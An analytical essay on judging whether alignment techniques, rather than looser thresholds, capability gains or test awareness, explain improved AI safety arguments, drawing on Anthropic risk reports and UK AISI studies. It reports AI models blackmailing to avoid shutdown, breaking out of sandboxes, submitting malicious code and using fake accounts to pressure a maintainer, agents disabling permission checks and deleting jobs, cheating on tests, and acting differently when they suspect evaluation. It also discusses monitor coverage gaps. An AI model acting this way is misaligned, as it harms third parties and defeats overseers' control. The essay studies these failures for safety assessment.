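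By August 2026, Anthropic had said publicly that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or states that chain together previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer could stop them. rud.is reports that Anthropic listed ten security controls and redacted caveats on six of them, without indicating which six. An outside assessor has to take much of what Anthropic says about its security on trust.

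The premise can also weaken even if the controls stay the same. Anthropic expects attackers to benefit from more capable models faster than defenders. It also expects theft to become more attractive as the company closes off easier ways to get a model's abilities, such as training a copy on the model's outputs.

Diplomacy could have the opposite effect. If the main AI powers signed an enforceable treaty, the same model with the same security would become easier to argue safe. For its two most demanding thresholds, Anthropic recommends that the industry aim for roughly SL4, the fourth of RAND's five security levels. The exact requirement depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, and developers inside such a regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats.

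### Filters that were off for eleven months

When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, its plan for preventing misuse relied first on real-time classifiers, automatic filters that read a conversation and block help with biological weapons. In August 2026 the company disclosed that, from May 2025 until April 2026, the filters had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, and rud.is takes the same figures from the report.

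A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could later review what the filters would have flagged. An assessor who treated blocking and later review as independent protections would therefore have overestimated overall safety. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got hired by one of those vendors.

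Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message from the period to find out whether anyone had exploited the gap. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the model's defences. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, and serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated contact. However, the search would have missed any harmful conversation that Sonnet 5 didn't recognise.

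The more lasting effect was reduced confidence. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. It also corrected its February 2026 report, which had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The correction raised the rating of the risk at that time from very low to low.

Anthropic published its more reassuring rating while the filters were off, and lowered it after discovering the gap and turning them on. In order of publication, the ratings therefore show a decline even though protection had improved. A corrected record would show weaker protection from May 2025 to April 2026 and a recovery afterwards, neither of which was caused by alignment research.

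Companies also change safeguards deliberately. After launching Fable 5, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful requests and on research with both good and bad uses. If the new classifier stops as much harm as the old one, the model has simply become more useful, but if it stops less, the safety argument made at launch no longer applies to the product.

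How well monitoring works depends heavily on how much of the traffic the monitor checks. According to rud.is, Anthropic's main internal monitor checked 25 percent of the consequential actions taken through common coding tools, but only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that involved tools. If a model takes ten suspicious actions and the monitor samples each independently, the chance that it checks at least one is 94 percent at the higher rate and 2 percent at the lower.

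Some activity was not monitored at all. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that Anthropic has since extended this kind of monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. This strengthens arguments that rely on monitoring, even if the monitor itself is no better.

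### Rewriting the policy

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that unilateral commitment. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

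Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development of models that cross the threshold for automated AI research in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong safety argument. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic's precautions are weaker than theirs. In other cases, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a delay but does not promise one. The same model with the same evidence could therefore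 face a required delay one year and none the next because a competitor had caught up.

Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the commitments don't cover what he considers the most likely case, a close competitor with worse safety measures. He also objects that the policy calls for a "strong argument" without an independent judge of what counts as strong, and that a company can always convince itself if enough depends on the answer. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety". The company has also promised little at some of the remaining thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that when a model crosses the threshold for high-stakes sabotage, Anthropic commits to describing the model's capabilities and how it monitors the model.

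Anthropic also reworded two thresholds between February and August 2026.

| Threshold | Wording in February | Wording by August |
|---|---|---|
| New chemical or biological weapons | The model could significantly help moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and the damage could far exceed that of COVID-19 | The model could functionally substitute for scarce world-leading specialists, and the damage could be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse |
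| Automated research | The model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one | The model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |

The weapons threshold now requires a model to give its users more help, but the weapon needn't be as destructive. Anthropic said it made the change to "better track the threat model of concern". According to The Next Web, the August report acknowledges that Anthropic's models may significantly help relevant attackers, but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold. The models may have met the old threshold's requirement for help. Whether they met all of it depends on how destructive the resulting weapons could be, so the August verdict can't be compared directly with February's.

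Anthropic revised the research threshold twice. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that "doubling" referred to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The distinction mattered because the median participant in its staff survey had estimated that Opus 4.6 doubled productivity. Doubling progress is a demanding standard. In an example from a footnote to the policy, if computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

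The July revision settled a harder case, in which AI progress would have slowed to half its usual speed but AI tools brought it back to normal. The tools have doubled progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, but the threshold is not met, because the July wording requires progress to be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much. Anthropic argues that a steady trend gives little reason to expect runaway acceleration, which is what the threshold is meant to catch. It concedes that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". In August the company put the speed-up in its own research at less than double, so the July change probably didn't decide the August verdict.

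Zvi sees such changes as part of a pattern in which developers take the rules seriously but not literally. He expects a developer to modify a threshold, or find some other way to ignore it, when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects a developer to act when a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed a threshold. He accepts that good evidence can justify a looser rule, but wants a much higher bar for changing a rule while a decision is pending, because a company in a hurry to release something will find reasons to change it.

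Anthropic's history gives some support to both sides. In 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, explaining that those abilities, at the levels it had first set, did not justify ASL-3. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer from its testing because the science was too immature to support a precise number. Any organisation that writes rules for a technology before it exists will have to correct some of them. But a company that learns more about a threat should sometimes find that its old threshold was too lax, so an assessor can check how often the corrections make the rules stricter.

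A policy can also change by leaving a danger out. Zvi notes that version 3.0 no longer includes checks for help with nuclear or radiological weapons, or for cyberattacks, and wonders whether cyberattacks were dropped because the models would pass every test. Rud.is finds that cyber incidents drove more of the changes in the August report than anything else, although the policy has no cyber threshold for a model to cross.

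### Absolute and added risk

The bar can also apply to either added risk, which Anthropic's policy calls marginal risk, or absolute risk, which is all the risk that remains after a company's precautions.

A model's added risk and its absolute risk can diverge quickly. In a hypothetical case, a model gives attackers a 0.2 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the bar is 0.1 percent. A competitor then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, so that four-fifths of those attacks would succeed even without the first model. The first model's added risk falls to 0.04 percent, which is under the bar, but its absolute risk is still 0.2 percent and the world is more dangerous than before. A dispute like this could already arise over real models. According to rud.is, GLM 5.3, which is freely available, is as capable as Mythos 5. If so, restricting Mythos 5 prevents less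 harm than its abilities alone would suggest.

This discount suits misuse, because an attacker who can't use one model may switch to another. It suits sabotage less well, because a rival's model has no access to Anthropic's training systems and so does little to reduce the harm a Claude model could do there.

Anthropic's policy puts some limits on arguments from added risk. The company must acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small. If risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on added risk to justify going ahead, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. These rules make a switch from absolute to added risk visible, but they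 don't stop a company from using that switch to extend its safety argument to a more dangerous model.

### Judging both years on the same terms

Economists face a similar problem when they measure growth. If a country bakes the same amount of bread in each of two years but the price doubles, the value of its output doubles too. Statisticians remove this effect by valuing both years' output at one year's prices.

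An assessor can do the same with safety arguments by judging the old and new systems under one set of terms. The terms need to specify who can use the model, which thieves the security has to stop, which dangers count, how the thresholds are worded, and whether the risk standard applies to absolute or added risk. The assessor should treat safeguards as they actually operated, so the filters on Anthropic's feedback platforms count as off until April 2026.

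In this invented example, a company measures how much a model raises a team's chance of making a dangerous pathogen. In year 1 the threshold is "significant help", which the company takes to mean 10 percentage points, and its best model adds 8. In year 2 the company rewrites the threshold to mean replacing a specialist, which it sets at 30 points, and its new model adds 22. In both years the company argues that its model falls below the threshold.

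| Threshold used | Year 1 model (8 points) | Year 2 model (22 points) | Limit of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year's own | Covered | Covered | Rises from 10 to 30 |
| Older threshold for both | Covered | Not covered | 10 in both years |
| Newer threshold for both | Covered | Covered | 30 in both years |

The apparent tripling in the level of capability that the company can argue is safe comes from the change in threshold. There is no gain if either threshold is applied throughout. Under the older threshold, the new model isn't covered unless the company can make a different argument, such as one based on safeguards. The newer threshold would have let the company cover a 22-point model in year 1 if it had had one. The assessor can conclude this without deciding whether the company had good reasons for rewriting the threshold.

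The choice of terms can also matter when techniques have improved. Suppose a company builds much better filters against public misuse and, in the same year, restricts its strongest model to its own staff. On the older terms, with the public as users, the filters extend coverage. On the newer terms, there is no public use to filter, so the same research appears worthless. It is best to report both results, since each is the correct answer to a different question. Neither replaces a judgment about the real setting, which anyone deciding whether to release the model needs.

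Some old terms are too vague to apply again. Anthropic's earlier wording about significant help, for instance, had no number like the 10 points in the example. Two careful assessors could disagree about whether a model met that older threshold, and if they do, they should record the model's status under it as unclear.

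## Testing whether an alignment technique made the difference

Judging both years on the same terms removes the effect of a looser threshold or a smaller release. If coverage still grew, alignment research may have been the cause, but before crediting it, an assessor needs evidence that a particular technique changed how a model behaves and that the case for the model's safety now depends on that change.

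### Four kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence in this table rules out a different rival explanation.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model behaves better when trained with the technique than without it | Differences in the models' size, original training data or terms of release | Whether the improvement extends beyond the test |
| Two equally capable models behave differently, and only one had the technique | General capability as the cause | Other differences in their training |
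| The model also does better on audits that the training did not target | Practice on the test itself | Failings that those audits miss too |
| The technique now supports a named premise that used to rest on a capability limit | A better score that makes no difference to the safety argument | Whether the premise is true |

None of the first three shows whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test.

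Training the same base model twice comes closest to a controlled experiment. A base model has learned from a huge collection of text but has had no further training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained base models on synthetic documents about how a model should behave, then gave them ordinary alignment fine-tuning. Two models trained on different documents could end up with different values even though their fine-tuning was identical, so the documents must explain the difference.

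Running this experiment on a frontier model would mean paying for much of its training twice. A cheaper substitute is to compare versions from different stages of one model's training. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that all the severe incidents of one kind, in which the model took unwanted actions, involved early versions that came before some of the company's most effective training interventions. This is encouraging, but the later versions may have differed in other ways. An assessor would also need to know how heavily people used each version, since a less-used version has fewer chances to cause an incident.

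Outside tests can help compare models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) describes a method in which a model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company and gets opportunities to sabotage safety research. In a later round of testing, AISI found no unprompted sabotage. It also checked how often models would continue sabotage that was already under way. The rates were 7 percent for Mythos Preview, 4 percent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 percent for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7.

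Mythos Preview scored only slightly higher than Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's capability index, so general capability probably doesn't explain the gap between them. Something in their training might explain it, but this result doesn't show what.

### Training that carried over, and training that didn't

The most informative published experiments are in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They began with a failure that Anthropic had reported in 2025. In fictional dilemmas, models from several companies, including Anthropic's own Claude 4 models, sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

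Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the behaviour. Anthropic's alignment training might have accidentally encouraged it, the model might have picked it up from training meant to improve its abilities, or safety training might have failed to cover the situations where it appeared. They came to favour the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. When it had to act by itself, it fell back on what it had absorbed from its original training text, which probably included science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

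Most of the experiments further trained Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 or their base models. Anthropic had finished the original training of Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 before it published the dilemmas, so neither model's original training data could have described them. The main score was the average rate of misbehaviour on three "honeypots", tests that tempt a model to do something wrong: blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

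Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 imitations of the honeypot tests, in which the model resisted the temptation, reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. New answers were then generated under extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to act openly, and the instructions were deleted before training. These answers contained more ethical reasoning, and training on them worked much better.

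| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Approximate size (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Imitation honeypots, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Imitation honeypots, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 29 million | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

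The advice data did as much good as about 28 times as many tokens of imitation honeypots. In these conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight, and asks the model what to do. The result is surprising because the model has no tools and never faces the dilemma itself.

The quality of the answers mattered a lot. In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, hardly lower than with no extra training.

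The honeypot results alone give no basis for choosing between the last two rows of the table. Kutasov and colleagues therefore ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour and which none of this training had targeted. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. Training on imitation honeypots had nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the honeypots but had not reduced it on this assessment.

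An assessor who saw only the honeypot scores would have given both techniques the same credit. Training on the imitation honeypots also spoiled a useful test. A high honeypot score had been a sign of wider problems, and the training removed that sign while leaving most of the problems in place.

Released models showed a similar pattern. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only ones that Anthropic trained on the imitations. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had the newer kinds of training.

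Other methods also carried over to situations unlike the training. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In another, researchers put four versions of a small model through reinforcement learning, and the three that had first been trained on such documents kept their advantage over the fourth. Safety training also worked slightly better when its conversations included tools, even though the model had no reason to use them.

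These results satisfy two of the four tests, because they compare the same model with and without a technique and include an audit that the training didn't target. But the researchers tried many datasets and judged them largely by their honeypot scores, so the winning dataset's score may be partly luck. Its result on the separate audit is better evidence.

Neither comparison rules out the possibility that training on thousands of ethical dilemmas makes a model quicker to detect tests of its ethics. Its results on both the audit and the honeypots would then improve, but its behaviour in real use might improve less.

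Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, and they say they don't know how the methods will scale. They don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. They also say that Anthropic's audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was less optimistic about the field in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

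The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over, although their first attempt did not. If Lindsey is right about how common such failures are, an assessor should assume that any improvement from a new technique is narrow until a separate audit shows otherwise, even though the advice data worked.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A model can also get a better safety score simply by being more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined each model's results on a set of capability benchmarks into a single score and found that many safety benchmarks closely tracked it. For example, one popular benchmark contains questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions, and a model that knows more will tend to do better. A company could present such a gain as progress in safety when it had only built a more capable model.

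A correlation between capability and safety scores doesn't prove that capability raises the scores, because newer models usually get better safety training as well. One way to account for capability is to estimate how much improvement it alone would predict. Suppose that, among models without a certain technique, a safety score rises by half a point for each level of capability. A new model with the technique is 10 levels above an older model without it and scores 12 points more. The trend would predict 5 of those points, which leaves at most 7 for the technique and everything else that changed. This estimate doesn't settle how to divide credit when causes interact.

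For models that act by themselves, greater capability can make the safety record worse rather than better, because a model has to be fairly skilled to break out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it is supposed to work. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes AISI's study of cheating in cybersecurity tests. The GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet for answers, while the Claude models got round the restrictions of their sandbox.

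AISI concluded that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not only on its ability. AISI's automated monitor may have missed some attempts, so AISI treats its measured cheating rates as lower bounds. A model that cheats more subtly could therefore appear to cheat less.

Before adjusting a safety score for capability, it helps to consider whether greater capability would be expected to raise or lower the score. A stronger model may answer more questions truthfully only because it knows more. Greater capability is a less plausible explanation for a stronger model breaking out of a sandbox less often.

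### A fall from 39 percent to 3 percent

In November 2026 Anthropic reported such an improvement. It placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did this in 39 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

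The newer models got out of the sandbox much less often than Mythos 5, although they could probably have done so more easily, so weaker capabilities are an unlikely explanation. In its system cards, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across its cybersecurity tests, and that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every such test that it reports. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, though it relied partly on information from Anthropic. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also reports that Mythos 5.2 was better at finding security flaws.

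A better understanding of what the rules allowed may partly explain the stronger models' behavior, but it can't fully explain it either, because Mythos 5 apparently understood the rules well enough. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during reckless or destructive actions and found signs that it was aware it was doing something wrong.

However, this comparison starts with Mythos 5, an unusually bad model, so any replacement would probably look better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. To measure a technique's effect, an assessor would also want the scores of several earlier models.

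Narrow training is a more serious possibility. In July 2026, AISI discovered that models had acted against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that block cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise. In the worst case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI found no real-world harm.

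AISI published its first report on 4 August, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Any company would have wanted to fix such a conspicuous problem. If Anthropic trained the later models on situations resembling the sandbox test, those models could have reached the same low rates without becoming much safer elsewhere, as happened with the imitation honeypots. The percentages can't show whether this happened, because they come from a single test and don't show which training produced them.

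Other tests do not show a general improvement. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the released product's extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Obeying a malicious user is a different failing from ignoring the limits of a task, so Opus 5.5 might really have improved at respecting those limits. But showing that would require audits that check whether it ignores task limits in unfamiliar settings.

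### Whether the model thought it was a test

The remaining rival explanation is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one AISI alignment test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic tried to measure whether its models acted on it by having an investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript from its automated audit. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that signs of test awareness inside the model were connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2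 scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

A rough calculation shows how much awareness would have to do to explain the whole fall in the sandbox test. Assume that Mythos 5's rate of 39 percent was unaffected by awareness, and that Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying tendency to misbehave. Let *q* be the share of scenarios in which awareness of a test keeps the newer model from misbehaving when it otherwise might. The observed rate is then

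39% × (1 − *q*).

For this to equal 3.1 percent, *q* has to be about 92 percent. If awareness restrained the model every time it considered that it might be in a test, AISI's figure of 96 percent would be more than enough. Anthropic's figure of 43 percent would bring the rate down only to about 22 percent, and something else would have to explain the rest. Both figures come from other tests, so this calculation shows only what someone would have to believe to attribute the whole improvement to awareness, which is that merely suspecting a test nearly always changes what the model does.

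There is some reason to doubt that. Mythos 5.2 was more aware than Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's measure, yet their rates in the sandbox were almost identical. Awareness also doesn't always make models behave better. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. A model that thinks its victims are imaginary may feel free to attack, while one that thinks it is being graded may hold back. A single figure for "awareness" could combine these two opposite effects.

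Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its talk of simulation may therefore have been as much an excuse as a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning. Good behaviour in the same circumstances deserves less weight, because a badly aligned model that recognised the test would have a reason to behave well.

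A direct experiment would be more useful than either percentage. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts how Sonnet 4.5's rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to zero. Lindsey's team responded by steering the model (altering its internal activity as it runs) to suppress its awareness of being tested, and misbehaviour then rose in some tests. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the two models that Anthropic had trained on imitation honeypots, which was another reason to distrust its perfect score.

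The same experiment on the sandbox test would help a great deal. If Mythos 5.2 still misbehaved in about 3 percent of scenarios after steering, awareness would be a poor explanation for the low rate. A rise to 30 percent would suggest that awareness had been the main reason for it. Steering can disturb a model in other ways, so researchers would also need to steer it in unrelated directions and check that this didn't cause a similar rise.

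cheema's complaint is that Anthropic measures how common awareness is, but offers almost no estimate of how far it changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that, people who have studied the same models can reach different conclusions. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests.

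Training probably accounts for part of the fall from 39 percent. The newer models were able to misbehave, and awareness would need to have an extraordinarily large effect to explain the improvement alone. It is too early to credit a named technique or to assume that the thirteenfold improvement extends to real work.

### When a technique supports a premise

A technique can pass every test so far and still add nothing to coverage. An assessor has to find the premise in the safety argument that the technique supports and check what supported that premise before the technique was used.

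Anthropic's August 2026 risk report divides its argument about misalignment into numbered claims, which makes this test easier. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight unnoticed. This claim is about a limit on capability, so making models better behaved doesn't support it. Another claim is that expected harm from known misalignment is low. Fewer break-outs from sandboxes would support this, if the improvement holds outside the test. Anthropic also argues that its training processes are somewhat unlikely to have produced severe misalignment that it doesn't know about. Training on data like the advice data could support this claim.

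The deletion test shows whether a technique has replaced a capability limit. In the earlier invented example about Opus 4.6, deleting the claim that the model couldn't hide dangerous goals left a risk of 0.05 percent, above the stricter bar of 0.01 percent. Suppose a new technique reduces the initial chance of dangerous goals from 5 percent to 0.5 percent.

| Deleted | Risk with the old training | Risk with the new technique | Below 0.01% with the technique? |
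|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | 0.05% | 0.005% | Yes |
| Concealment and execution | 2.5% | 0.25% | No |

With the new technique, the developer no longer needs to claim that the model is bad at hiding its goals, because the argument would cover even a model that was excellent at hiding them, provided that the safeguards worked against it. One could fairly say that alignment research had replaced one capability limit. But the second row shows that the argument still needs the claim about execution, which rests partly on another capability limit. If better deception would also let the model defeat the safeguards, the technique hasn't made up for the loss of the first limit.

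The hard part is justifying the 0.5 percent figure. A drop in visible misbehaviour from 22 to 1 percent doesn't imply a similar drop in the chance of hidden goals, because a model hiding its goals would try to behave well in the tests. Researchers could train models to have hidden goals and see whether the technique removes them, though such models may differ from ones that develop the goals naturally. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its own argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

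### Progress that coverage misses

Safety can also improve when no one can confidently argue that a system is safe. For example, Sam Bowman's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes relying on about six separate checks and openly accepts this limitation.

The developer audits the model several times during fine-tuning. If staff find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again with a correction. They keep monitoring the model after release and repeat this process if something goes wrong. Bowman gives a modest example from Claude 3.7. Tests of partly trained versions showed that the model was cheating on coding tasks, and Anthropic partly corrected this by adjusting its fine-tuning.

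Suppose that one training run in ten produces a dangerously misaligned model, that the checks catch 90 percent of such models, and that they never reject a good one. The developer retrains until a model passes. The chance that the model it releases is dangerous is then

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

The checks have reduced the danger about ninefold. But if the safety argument has to show that the chance is below 0.1 percent, the model isn't covered with or without them, so someone who looked only at coverage would record no progress for the year.

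In reality the developer wouldn't know that the checks catch 90 percent. Bowman recommends having a red team build misaligned models designed to get past the checks. If the red team succeeds, the developer learns of a weakness. If it fails, the evidence for safety is only indirect, because the team can build only a few of the many possible kinds of misaligned model.

Retraining can also make the checks less reliable, because each time the developer rejects a model and tries again, it favours models that pass, including any that pass by evading detection. Bowman thinks that a full set of excellent checks might remain reliable through thousands of attempts, while two or three could fail after a handful. If the checks in the example caught only half of the dangerous models, the chance of releasing one would be about 5.3 percent, but the company would still see a model that had passed every check.

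To deal with this, an assessor can report an estimated range for the reduction in risk alongside the coverage figure. Here the range would be about twofold to ninefold, with no new systems covered. The estimate is less certain than a sound safety argument would be, but leaving it out would treat the checks as worthless.

Such progress may not last as models improve. Bowman designed the approach for early systems with roughly the abilities of human experts. He expects its main assumptions to start failing for systems much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, because they might get past the checks in ways no human red team would think to try.

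## Dividing credit among several causes

When coverage grows, a better technique is seldom the only change. The models have usually become more capable too, and the company may have tightened its security. How much credit the technique deserves depends partly on arithmetic and partly on what the person asking wants to know.

### Causes that multiply

In this invented example, a system's annual risk is the chance that it attempts serious harm times the chance that the attempt succeeds. These start at 2 percent and 5 percent, so the risk is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The next model is more capable, so an attempt is ten times as likely to succeed. The company tightens its security, which divides the chance of success by 4, and an alignment technique divides the chance of an attempt by 5. The risk is now 0.004 × 0.125 = 0.0005, half what it was.

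The amount of risk the technique subtracts depends on when we apply it. If we apply it before anything else changes, the risk falls from 0.001 to 0.0002, a drop of 0.0008. If we apply it just after the rise in capability, the risk falls from 0.01 to 0.002, a drop ten times as large. Yet the technique cuts the risk fivefold in both cases.

Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition.

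| Cause | Effect on risk | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| More capable model | × 10 | +2.303 |
| Tighter security | ÷ 4 | −1.386 |
| Alignment technique | ÷ 5 | −1.609 |
| All three | ÷ 2 | −0.693 |

Apart from rounding, the last column adds up, and the technique's entry is the same in any order. Security and the technique together contribute a reduction of 2.996, and the technique supplies 1.609 of that, or about 54 percent. The more capable model cancels out most of this reduction, leaving a net change of 0.693. Dividing 1.609 by the net change would give the technique 232 percent of the credit, which makes no sense.

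A small share of an improvement measured in logarithms can still be a substantial gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much algorithmic improvements reduced the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard. It accounts for a 3,360-fold improvement by 2023 and attributes 88 percent of that, in logarithms, to a new model design called the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The other 12 percent still reduces the computation by a factor of about 2.6.

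Ordinary percentages can mislead in the other direction. Once capability has risen, security alone would remove 75 percent of the risk and the technique alone would remove 80 percent. These figures add up to 155 percent, but the two measures together would remove 95 percent. The heads of security and alignment could each report an accurate figure, and a board that added the two would be badly misinformed. According to *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, the shares of a disease attributed to separate exposures can also add up to more than 100 percent.

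The logarithms add up only if each measure works as well alongside the other as it does alone. When Gundlach and colleagues tested several improvements one at a time, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the same improvements together gave a gain of only 7.9. Safety measures could overlap in the same way. Suppose the technique mostly prevents clumsy attempts, which the security would have stopped anyway. The two measures might then divide the risk by 12 instead of 20. The logarithm of the combined reduction would be 2.485, which is 0.511 less than the sum of the separate effects, and the assessor would need a rule for dividing that shortfall between the two measures.

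### When the verdict is yes or no

Credit is harder to divide when the result is only whether a system is covered. This table uses the earlier example without the overlap and starts after the rise in capability.

| Measures in place | Risk | Covered at a bar of 0.001? | At 0.0022? | At 0.003? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01 | No | No | No |
| Security alone | 0.0025 | No | No | Yes |
| Technique alone | 0.002 | No | Yes | Yes |
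| Both | 0.0005 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A natural way to judge the technique is to ask whether the system would be covered without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and use it to ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. The deletion test for load-bearing premises is the same idea.

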